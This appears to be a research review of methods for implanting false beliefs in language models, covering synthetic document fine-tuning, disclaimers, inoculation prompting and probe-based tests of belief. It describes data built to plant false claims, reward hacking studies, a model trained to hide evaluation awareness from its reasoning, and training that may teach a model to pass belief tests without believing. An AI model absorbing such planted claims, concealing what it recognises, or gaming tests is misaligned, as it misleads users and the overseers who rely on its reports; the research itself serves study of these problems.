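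When they left these conversations out, the facts "leaked" into answers without the tag. The leakage score was 0.56 at the lowest of three learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights, and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher two, though it is unclear exactly what this score measures. In a separate comparison of the same three rates, belief without the tag stayed at its original level only at the lowest rate. With the tag, all three rates produced the same level of belief within 64 training steps, so a developer who tested only with the tag would have seen no difference between them.

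### Disclaimers on false documents

Slocum and colleagues tested explicit disclaimers by adding one to the top of every synthetic document they normally used to implant a false claim. A generic version described the text as a synthetic document "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarised the false account and identified which parts were wrong.

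The effect of the disclaimers depended on how plausible the claim was. Both disclaimers reduced belief in what Slocum and colleagues call egregious claims, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, which included technical falsehoods ("Roman concrete self-heals by absorbing atmospheric methane") and invented news events. The toy model predicts a difference in this direction, but it also predicts that the disclaimers would somewhat reduce belief in the plausible claims.

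Making the disclaimer more conspicuous didn't help. One version described the text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and models still came to believe the plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on conversations that contained the false claim, with a disclaimer at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The disclaimer in the user's message worked slightly better, but both placements again reduced belief only in the egregious claims.

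When Slocum and colleagues asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents on many topics as highly synthetic. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either don't use this ability during training, or do use it and absorb the claims anyway. The training loss makes the second possibility more plausible. A model could represent "this article is false" at every token, and training would still push it to predict "450", partly by changing weights that it also uses when there is no disclaimer.

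For comparison, their standard method puts a meaningless prefix, "DOCTAG", before every synthetic document and excludes the prefix from the loss. It also mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages without the prefix. The prefix had little effect on belief. If a model had tied its belief to the prefix, the belief would have disappeared in normal conversations, where the prefix is absent. The prefix did reduce how often the model brought up the claim in answers to only distantly related questions.

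The training mixture probably explains this. Almost none of the unmarked web pages discuss the implanted claim, so they train a model not to bring it up unprompted but do little to train it to answer "350" when someone asks about cakes. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Axel Højmark and Jérémy Scheurer (2026) report dropping the prefix so that models would use implanted facts more readily in tests. Their impression from their experiments was that this helped, but they did not measure the effect.

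### Whether a persona absorbs the update

One version of the experiment did prevent the model from believing the claims. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations that began with a system prompt, which is a block of instructions. The prompt contained the full false account, a label marking it as false, and the instruction "you must pretend as if these facts are true". After training, they removed the system prompt and asked about the claims as usual. The model did not believe any of them, including the plausible ones.

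Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction shifts the model into a persona that isn't trying to tell the truth, and that training then changes the weights behind this persona while leaving the model's normal, truthful character alone. This would fit Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that models can take on a character without much change in their truth probe scores. However, Slocum and colleagues didn't look for such a persona inside the model. The successful condition also differed from the simple disclaimers in three ways at once: it used conversations, told the model to pretend, and put the whole false account in the prompt.

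The conversation format can be at most part of the explanation. Conversations without disclaimers implanted claims about as well as documents did when the loss covered both sides, and somewhat less well when it covered only the assistant's replies. Adding disclaimers to conversations protected only against egregious claims. The format does seem to matter, though, because the instruction to pretend was less effective at the top of a document than in a conversation. In documents, it prevented belief in the egregious claims and substantially reduced belief in others when the model had to choose between the true and false accounts, but it did not eliminate belief entirely.

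That leaves the false account in the prompt. A model that has just read that cakes bake at 450°F, and that it must go along with this, already expects the assistant to say "450". There is then little left for training to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much a prompt explains a response in advance as

$$A = \log \frac{p(y \mid s, x)}{p(y \mid n, x)},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns before training, $y$ is a response to input $x$, $s$ is a context that asks for the unwanted behaviour and $n$ is a neutral one.

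Suppose the original model gives "450" a probability of 1% in a neutral context, 2% after a generic disclaimer and 90% after the instruction to pretend. The loss on "450" is then 4.6 nats in the neutral context, 3.9 after the disclaimer and 0.1 after the instruction to pretend, which leaves training little to remove in the last case. In the toy model, the instruction to pretend corresponds to starting with $b = 7$. Training then has to raise $a + b$ only from 3 to 4, so $a$ rises from −4 to −3.5 and the probability of "450" without the marker stays at about 3%. A prompt that already makes the claim likely is enough to produce this result, so the model doesn't need a separate persona.

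In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. They also fine-tuned models on insecure code, which usually causes emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts prevented most of this.

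The prompt's wording mattered. A meaningless trigger in the training prompts did not prevent the wider bad behaviour, and neither did a placebo that resembled an effective prompt but didn't mention that the code contained errors. A model could have fitted the training data by behaving badly only after the trigger, but it evidently did not. This is strong evidence that a marker's presence alone isn't enough, and that a marker works better when it already makes the model expect what follows.

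Tan and colleagues then created the expectation by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob" and in capitals when it said "You are Alice". In a second round of training, all the answers were in capitalised Spanish. Prompting with "You are Bob" in this round reduced the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The persona explanation also fits the Bob result, but the model had learned to associate Bob with Spanish, not with being untruthful.

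In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that elicited an unwanted behaviour more strongly before training were better at reducing it when used during training, as the expectation account predicts. Researchers can therefore choose a prompt by testing candidates on the model before training, which takes little compute.

Expectation alone doesn't explain all of the results for false claims. Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer summarised the false account, so it should also have made the claim easy to predict, yet it didn't stop the model from believing plausible claims. This is the best evidence that the instruction to pretend has an effect of its own. A possible complication is that, if the loss covered the disclaimer in the documents but not the system prompt in the conversations, the documents also trained the model to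 write out the false summary.

A cleaner experiment would put the same false account in the system prompt of every conversation and vary only the comment on it. One group would have no comment, another would have "this is false", and a third would have an instruction to pretend. If the group with no comment were as well protected as the group told to pretend, the persona explanation would be unnecessary. Sutradhar and Roger's tag is close to the no-comment condition because it states the fact without telling the model to pretend. In their most careful training run, the model showed the belief only when the tag was present, so some protection seems possible without pretending. But their model was much smaller, and it was also trained on the extra conversations, which showed it how to respond without the tag.

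#### What remains after the prompt is gone

These methods make a model show a behaviour less often by default, but they do not remove the behaviour. Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other system prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that restored the behaviour most strongly produced activations similar to those from the training prompt. Similarity in activations predicted this effect better than similarity in wording or meaning, although the evidence is only correlational.

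The boundary can also be imprecise. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained on unsafe material behind an invented "quarantine" token. Replacing the token with ordinary English synonyms, or negating the instruction that contained it, often still brought out the bad behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. If the same is true of false claims, a model trained to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F might give that temperature even when a user tells it not to pretend.

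Training that keeps a model from believing a claim also doesn't necessarily teach it that the claim is false. A model that answers "350" after the pretend training may have learned that the 450°F account exists and is wrong, or it may have learned almost nothing from the conversations and deny 450°F only by inference.

### Code marked "do not use"

Warnings might work better for code than for facts, because they can state what to do with the code. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on code with security flaws. Some training examples presented the flawed code as correct, and others surrounded it with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Each set also contained clean code. Enkhbayar then asked the models for ordinary database, file and login code and counted how many outputs contained the flaws.

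| Training | Outputs with flawed code | Outputs with the warning text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0% |
| Flawed code, no warning | 83.3% | 0% |
| Flawed code with warning | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws, no code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references, such as hacking in fiction | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra clean code | 10.0% | 0% |

Flawed code clearly became more common despite the warnings, but the warnings may still have given a useful amount of protection. Enkhbayar concludes that they gave essentially none, because the difference between 76.7% with warnings and 83.3% without was not statistically significant. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two rates are equal, especially in a small sample. All six rates for flawed code correspond to whole numbers out of 30, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition, with 23 flawed outputs in one and 25 in the other. A rough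 95% interval for the warnings' effect runs from lowering the rate by 27 percentage points to raising it by 14. The increase from 5 to 10 outputs after training on prose could also easily be chance.

The warning-trained model repeated the warning in 100% of its outputs, so it had not learned to present flawed code as good code. Someone who asks for a login page and gets insecure code labelled "DO NOT USE" has a useless answer, but not a misleading one. Enkhbayar counts this as a failure because the code is flawed. In this report's terms, though, the model might be mentioning the bad code rather than endorsing it.

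The warnings also did not reliably identify flawed code. If all outputs had a warning and only 76.7% had flawed code, nearly a quarter of the warnings were attached to code without the flaws. This supports Enkhbayar's view that the model had learned to reproduce a pattern. The clean code in the training data could have taught the model to associate flaws with warnings, but a warning cannot keep flawed code out of normal answers if the model writes the warning itself. Leaving the warning text out of the loss would be a simple way to test whether this was the problem.

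Enkhbayar also argues that models represent warning about flawed code and writing it in the same way. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. One feature's activation was 150 to 180 for flawed code, with or without a warning, and below 20 for safe code. However, this analysis used Gemma 2 2B rather than the Llama model from the behavioural experiment, so it can't show what the Llama model learned from the warnings. A feature for a type of code should also be active whenever that code is present, and the model could represent the warning with a different feature.

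Asking the model to write secure code or to act as a security expert had no effect on how often its code was flawed, but telling it that its training might be compromised reduced the rate to zero. If that result is reliable, the model could still avoid the flaws with the right prompt.

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a training prompt prevented most of the bad behaviour that training on insecure code would otherwise have caused on other topics, but the models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed. They suggest that the same effect explains why earlier researchers found less of this wider misbehaviour when the insecure code appeared in an educational context. A label can therefore change how an example affects a model's character without stopping the model from learning to produce the example.

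### Learning which sources to trust

In all of these experiments, the model had to interpret a marker using what it had already learned. Researchers can also teach a model what a marker means. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) did this with random strings in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, so that the model could not rely on the ordinary meaning of words like "false".

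They began with 4,000 famous people and gave each an alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model, in two stages:

1. The model saw definitions that linked aliases to people, along with separate questions and answers about the aliases. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". One tag always came with correct definitions, so the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The other tag always came with wrong definitions, which the answers contradicted.
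2. The model saw definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers about them. All of these definitions were correct.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered more accurately when an alias's definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions with different aliases and tags. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and its training loss was essentially the same on both kinds of definition. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from new text, an effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning.

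The effect depended on how well the tag predicted accuracy. When each tag came with correct definitions half the time, the model did not use the tags and learned more from definitions that matched the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag even more than on whether the definition matched the answers. It learned wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag better than correct definitions with the usually unreliable one. The effect was stronger in larger models and became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

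When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They don't know why. The difference between the two familiar tags is well established, but it might come as much from learning less after the unreliable tag as from learning more after the reliable one. So it may not be quite right to say that the model learned to trust the reliable tag.

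#### How a tag could change learning

Gradient alignment may explain the effect. After the first stage, the gradient for a new definition pointed in a more similar direction to the gradients for questions about its alias when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. Learning a definition with the reliable tag would therefore improve the model's answers more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that training on small batches of examples encourages this alignment. The effect weakened with larger batches, but the model's accuracy also fell in general, so this evidence is not conclusive.

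Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable kind. One test of this was whether a probe trained on the activations for a question about an alias could identify the tag that had come with the definition. The probe failed with the usual order of tag, alias and name, but succeeded when the tag came between the alias and the name.

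This matters for known-false claims because a model might learn less from an unreliable source and keep no record that the source was unreliable. It would then treat the 450°F claim as less likely to be true, but couldn't report who makes the claim or that it is wrong. The probe's failure is only weak evidence for this. With the usual order, the probe also couldn't detect whether an alias had a definition at all, even though the definitions clearly affected the model's answers, so it must have missed something the model had learned.

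#### From random tags to real disclaimers

Ordinary signs of credibility don't seem to have a similar effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their synthetic documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all, and found no clear difference in how strongly models believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Famous names may not predict accuracy reliably enough in ordinary text, or models may learn to use such cues only when questions elsewhere in the training data reward it.

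Even the word "not" has a limited effect during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the two tags. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias after "is" than after "is not". But "is" gave no advantage on questions about facts such as the country where the person had lived.

A next step would be a two-stage experiment with real disclaimers. A model would first train on many false documents with disclaimers, along with separate questions whose answers give the truth. It would then train on new documents with the same disclaimers but no questions. If the method works, the model should absorb fewer false claims from the second set, including the plausible kind that disclaimers failed to protect against. The first stage should also include questions such as "What wrong temperature does the leaflet give?", which a model could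 answer only if it had stored the false claim together with its source. Without such questions, the training could reward the model for simply ignoring the documents.

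## Checking whether a trained model believes the claim

A developer who has trained a model on documents about 450°F cakes, with or without disclaimers, still has to find out what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues built the broadest set of tests for this. The tests measure belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pre-training. They wanted models to believe false claims, but the tests are just as useful for checking that a model doesn't believe one, because a claim the model knows is false should fail most of the tests that a believed claim passes.

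### Twenty-four claims and three methods

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 claims of varying plausibility. Nine were egregious, including the cake claim, an inverse cube law of gravity, and the claim that Western intelligence faked the Berlin Wall. Five were subtler, such as the claim that children dream only in black and white until they are three or four. Five concerned events shortly before the model's training data ended, such as Kansas voters approving an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 (they rejected it). The last five concerned events after that date. For each claim they wrote a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true. In the context for the cake claim, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

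They then put each claim into Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model, and they kept the most effective one.
- **Knowledge editing.** They broke the universe context into single-sentence facts and wrote these into the weights with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).** Claude thought up types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, and then wrote and revised the documents. Llama trained on 40,000 of them, or about 20 million tokens, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

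The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is meant for short facts with a clear subject and object. An edit like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is too vague for the model to connect with the other edits, but adding context interferes with the representation of the subject that AlphaEdit relies on. Slocum and colleagues tried giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each fact, but this did not reliably help.

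### Direct questions and related tasks

The simplest test is to ask the model about the claim, using an open question or a choice between the true and false answers. A harder version shows the model the true and false universe contexts and asks which is more likely. For open questions, another model judges which account each answer fits and discards ambiguous answers. Discarding them can make a belief look firmer than it is. If 30 answers out of 100 fit the false account, 10 fit the true one and 60 are ambiguous, the reported belief rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

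Other tests never mention the claim. They include practical tasks, questions about the claim's consequences, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity. The bakery maintenance budget is one example. In another, Slocum and colleagues tested the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios by asking for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance in the northeastern United States. The SDF model estimated $66 million and explained the demand for such programmes with brain-scan studies that exist only in the false account. The prompted model also mentioned the Fibonacci effect, but estimated $23 million. The edited model gave about the same estimate as the prompted model and did not mention the effect.

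Across the 24 claims, prompting and SDF usually led the model to use the claim in these tests, though less often for egregious claims in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest.

Direct questions, such as "What temperature do cakes bake at?", are a weak test of belief. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied how diverse they were. Models trained on paraphrases of a single account answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much less likely to use the claim in related tasks.

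The probability the original model assigned to the false answer predicted fairly well how deeply SDF would implant the claim, with an $r^2$ of about 0.6 on most tests. The model's ratings of the claim's plausibility were a much weaker predictor.

### Whether the belief survives scrutiny

A model could use a claim in every related task without believing it, because it is pretending or following its prompt. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the models they had just been "finetuned on something false" and asked them to answer from common sense. The SDF model still said the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model said voters had rejected it. In general, this instruction lowered belief only slightly after SDF but substantially after prompting, which suggests that the prompt had not changed the model's underlying belief.

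An unmodified model that was explicitly told to pretend to believe the claims did well on direct questions, but much worse when told to scrutinise its reasoning. It also gave up many of the subtler claims when a false answer would have caused real harm, whereas the SDF model kept them. Both tests are useful for a claim marked as false, because a model that is only pretending should drop the claim when the stakes are high enough.

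#### Critique and the gravity case

In the critique test, the model is prompted to identify what is wrong with a passage that asserts the claim. SDF models usually failed to find the error unless the claim was very implausible. The Kansas model disputed a minor point, whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated the claim that the amendment had passed.

The gravity model was different. It correctly labeled the inverse cube law false in a critique but used the law in physics problems. The law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. These results don't fit the known-false pattern, in which a model would keep the law out of its physics.

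The critique may also overstate how much the gravity model doubts the cube law. The version of the prompt that Slocum and colleagues show attributes the passage to another language model "with some false beliefs", so a model that accepted the cube law could still pick it as the most likely mistake. A good control would give the same instruction with a passage stating the correct inverse square law. If the model called that false too, it would just be responding to the hint.

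#### Debate, evidence and longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues also had Claude argue against each claim over four turns. Prompted models often conceded, while SDF models mostly kept their position and often argued back with details from the false universe context.

Simulated web search results changed the SDF models' answers more than argument did. When a search returned the true account, the models were much less likely to assert the false one. But a search result that supported the false account similarly shifted the unmodified model's answers toward it, even though that model had given the true account without the search. Models evidently follow search results in either direction, so a model that changes its answer after a search may still have believed the claim firmly.

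To test whether longer reasoning reduces belief, researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, asked it to examine its knowledge critically, and varied how long it reasoned. They controlled the length in four ways, from specifying a number of steps to forcing an exact number of tokens, and none consistently reduced belief. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim in at most 10% of its reasoning traces, usually towards the truth for egregious claims and away from it for plausible ones. Beyond about 1,200 tokens it only repeated itself, so the experiment is weak evidence about newer models that can reason productively for much longer.

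### When a belief has no effect on later training

A belief can pass all of these tests and still fail to do what the developer wanted. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests run. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment, but a training prompt that says reward hacking is acceptable largely prevents this misalignment. They asked whether a belief implanted in advance could replace the prompt.

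Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The model then expressed this view when asked directly and in related contexts, maintained it in debates, and approved of its own hacking. The researchers next trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that it could pass by cheating.

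The belief did not protect the model from misalignment, although the prompt did in the same environment. Models that learned to hack after reading the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without reading them.

In another case, SDF could influence later training. Jose and Stastny wrote documents that associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, an association the original model lacked. After the same reinforcement learning, the model gave many more answers that judged actions by their consequences. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone. They conclude that SDF can create a new association more easily than override an old one.

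I would be cautious about extending this to claims about cakes. "Reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgment rather than a factual claim, and the documents made the model worse on one misalignment test even before reinforcement learning. The study also covers only one model and one training environment. But it shows that behavioural tests can miss something important about an implanted belief. Jose and Stastny mention a similar finding by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI. Training on documents about alignment improved scores in situations like those in the documents, but the improvement disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training.

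In their work on tagged facts, Sutradhar and Roger found a more basic gap between answering questions about a claim and using it. In an early attempt, they followed the tagged facts with short questions and answers. This raised belief to 90%, but the model didn't learn to reason from the facts without attributing them to the prompt. When they tried such examples again on a larger scale, the training didn't carry over to practical tasks.

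A model that doesn't use a claim may still believe it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims about its grader, the automated process that scores it in training. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other's said that it rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

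With a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues infer that the later model cares more about what the grader rewards. If so, a model can believe a claim but barely act on it because the claim is irrelevant to its goals. The smaller gap could also mean that the implanted belief was weaker in the earlier checkpoint, so researchers also need to question both copies directly.

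### Probing an implanted claim

A model trained to act as if a claim were true might still represent it as false. Slocum and colleagues ran two probe experiments to check for this.

For the first, they trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the implanted claims. Each was a multiple-choice question about what kind of thing something is (a company, an artist, a plant) followed by a right or wrong answer. They fitted the probe by logistic regression on the last-token activations in layer 35 of the modified Llama 3.3 70B. They then applied it to questions with one answer from the true account and one from the implanted account, such as 350°F and 450°F.

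The model counted as believing an implanted claim only if the probe scored that claim as true and the correct one as false, such as 450°F as true and 350°F as false. Random scoring would produce this result a quarter of the time. After either prompting or SDF, the probe scored most claims this way, except for the egregious ones.

In a summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues suggest that a high error rate on this test indicates genuine belief. Their prompting results count against using it alone, because prompted models had high error rates but abandoned the claims under scrutiny. The probe may have tracked the answer the prompt called for, as probes did in several of the role-play and conversation experiments. When Slocum and colleagues ran it again with a prompt that told the model to distrust its training, scores fell more for prompted claims than for SDF claims. A probe is therefore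 more informative when combined with a scrutiny test.

#### Adversarial probes

In the second experiment, Slocum and colleagues tested whether any single direction could separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, labelling every statement by whether it was really true, then tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic. Because the training set includes other implanted falsehoods labelled as false, the probe can learn whatever they have in common.

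This adversarial probe correctly classified most of the implanted falsehoods, including ones that an ordinary probe might have scored as true. But it detected none of the claims about events after the model's training data ended, and only two of the five about events shortly before. The most plausible implanted falsehoods don't seem to differ from facts in any general linear way.

The implanted true claims are an important control because, without them, the probe could detect recent training on synthetic documents instead of falsehood. When Slocum and colleagues left them out, the probe did better on claims about events before the cutoff, although two of those claims still often passed as true. Synthetic training evidently leaves traces that a probe can find.

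#### Why a separable claim may still be believed

Even with the control, the probe may be using something other than truth. Suppose that the first of two numbers tracks whether the model treats a claim as true, and the second tracks how surprising its training documents made it sound:

| Claim | Activation | Ordinary probe, $x_1$ | Adversarial probe, $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
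| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted falsehood | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

The adversarial probe gives every falsehood a negative score, even though the model treats the implanted falsehood exactly like a truth. Implanting a truth as a control would expose this problem if that truth were at (1, 2), because the probe would also give it −1. But if the documents for the true claims sounded less surprising, those claims would be closer to (1, 0) and the control would not reveal the problem.

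Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break down an adversarial probe and found that it relied partly on features for false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected if the model doubted the claims. But the probe also used features for things being normal rather than unusual, which may be because their synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did. Another feature responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as attaching a helium balloon to an elephant, so the model may store some implanted claims a little like hypotheticals.

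A probe's failure to separate a claim from the truth is also ambiguous. The after-cutoff claims contradicted nothing in the model's training data, so the model had no reason to reject them. We can't infer from the probe's failure on those claims what happens when a claim conflicts with something the model knows, as the claims about cakes do.

### Reading falsity with the Jacobian lens

A probe needs labelled examples, which introduce traces of the training process. Sutradhar and Roger instead looked for words such as "false" in the model's activations to evaluate prompt-conditioned SDF, their method of training one model to believe whatever is in the tag. Ordinary SDF needs a separate training run for each set of claims, but prompt-conditioned SDF should work for claims the model has never seen.

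The model counts as believing a tagged fact if it acts on the fact and never cites the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate was 9% for the original Qwen3-8B, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model did nearly as well as models given ordinary SDF when reasoning about consequences and estimates, but less well under pressure. The training may work less well on larger models, since Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the facts but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

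A model that goes along with a fact in its prompt may not believe it, so Sutradhar and Roger also examined the activations with a Jacobian lens. A simpler method, the logit lens, takes a middle-layer activation and converts it to words as if it came from the last layer. This can be misleading because the later layers would have transformed it first. The Jacobian lens approximates that transformation with a matrix. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $h_L$ is the final one, then

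$$J_\ell \approx \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}, \qquad \text{word scores} = W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),$$

where $\operatorname{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix that it normally uses to score the next token.

For example, suppose that in the last layer the first of two numbers promotes "oven" and the second promotes "false". The logit lens would interpret a middle-layer activation of (1, 0) as "oven". But if the later layers turn each unit of the first number into three units of the second, then

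$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the Jacobian lens gives "false".

The falsity readout is the number of the ten highest-scoring tokens that are on a list of words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", including Chinese equivalents because Qwen models often use them internally. Sutradhar and Roger averaged this count over layers 16 to 28. These are the results from just after the model had read the fact:

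| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The ordinary SDF models provide the best evidence that the readout measures something relevant to belief. Their readout was about fifty times lower for the false fact they had learned than for false facts they had not. If training had simply stopped them from representing anything as false, the readout would have been low for both. A model trained to believe the 450°F claim would presumably have a low readout for that claim and a higher one for the inverse cube law.

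The evidence for the prompt-conditioned model is weaker because its training also lowered the readout for other false statements. When Sutradhar and Roger put simple falsehoods from Marks and Tegmark's datasets in the prompt without a tag, the readout was 1.74 in the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, it was almost zero. Fitting a new lens to each trained model didn't change these results, so an outdated lens probably doesn't explain them.

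The readout also did not predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would defend. The model stood by 47% of false facts after two challenges, but the correlation between the readout and how often the model stood by a fact was only 0.03. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, in the expected direction.

### What a low readout leaves open

A low falsity readout can mean that the model believes the claim, or that the claim is unfamiliar and the model has no reason to represent it as false. A model that rejects the claim may also produce a low readout, because it may not represent the rejection in a form close to the word "false". The training documents present their claims as true and never follow them with "this is false", so training could make such words less likely to appear without changing whether the model accepts the claim.

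Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show how easily these methods can miss something. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to write a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised that it was being tested, but not to mention this in its reasoning. The sign labelled each conversation by whether the model had recognised a test. On one standard benchmark, the model wrote the sign 99.7% of the time but acknowledged in words only 17% of the time that it was answering test questions.

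Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. They used ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None did reliably better than chance. All of these had been fitted to the original model, which had not learned what the sign meant. Recognising a test is different from recognising a falsehood, and the readout can clearly detect falsity in an unmodified model. But if training has discouraged a model from expressing something, a low reading is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

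A high readout also doesn't distinguish denial by inference from known-false. The original Qwen3-8B could represent "New York City is the capital of Canada" as false just by knowing that the capital is Ottawa. The readout also counts words regardless of which claim they apply to, so a passage that correctly calls the claim about 450°F cakes a myth might produce a high readout because it is about a falsehood.

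#### Training against a test of belief

Prompt-conditioned models often wrote phrases such as "the provided facts state that" before using a fact. To discourage this, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only if it acted on the fact and never cited the prompt. This raised the belief rate, but the model could have earned the reward by learning not to mention the prompt. They acknowledge that the training makes their belief rate harder to trust.

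Suppose that half of a model's answers come from real belief and always pass the test, while the other half pass 10% of the time. The probability that a passing answer reflects belief is then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91.$$

If a model has a 50% chance of believing the claim, always passes the test when it does, and passes 10% of the time when it doesn't, then the probability that a model that passes believes the claim is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1) \approx 0.91$. If training teaches the model to pass 80% of the time without belief, this probability falls to $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8) \approx 0.56$. The overall pass rate rises from 55% to 90%, although the model is no more likely to believe the claim than before.

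In an extreme case, one of their failed runs at a high learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 100% by writing almost no reasoning, so it had nowhere to mention the prompt. Their final version avoided this, and they tested it on kinds of questions not used in training. They also didn't train against the falsity readout, which makes the readout more independent, though training a model not to express doubt might still affect it.

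The same problem would arise for someone trying to teach a model that the 450°F claim is false. If they trained the model until a probe scored the claim as false, that probe would no longer be good evidence of what the model believes. They would need to keep some tests out of training, preferably including tasks where the model has to use a baking temperature.

### What each pattern of results supports

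| Results | Best supported conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim, but doesn't use it in related tasks | A memorised answer | Whether the tasks gave the model a reason to use it |
| Uses the claim, but drops it under scrutiny or when it could cause harm | Pretending, or following the prompt | Whether the model would drop it without being told to scrutinise it |
| Uses and defends the claim, and an ordinary probe scores it as true | Belief | How the claim will affect later training |
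| Uses the claim in problems, but calls it false in a critique | A mixed state, as in the gravity case | Whether the critique prompt gave the answer away |
| Defends the claim, but an adversarial probe separates it from real knowledge | Belief, possibly with some doubt | Whether the probe detects doubt or traces of training |
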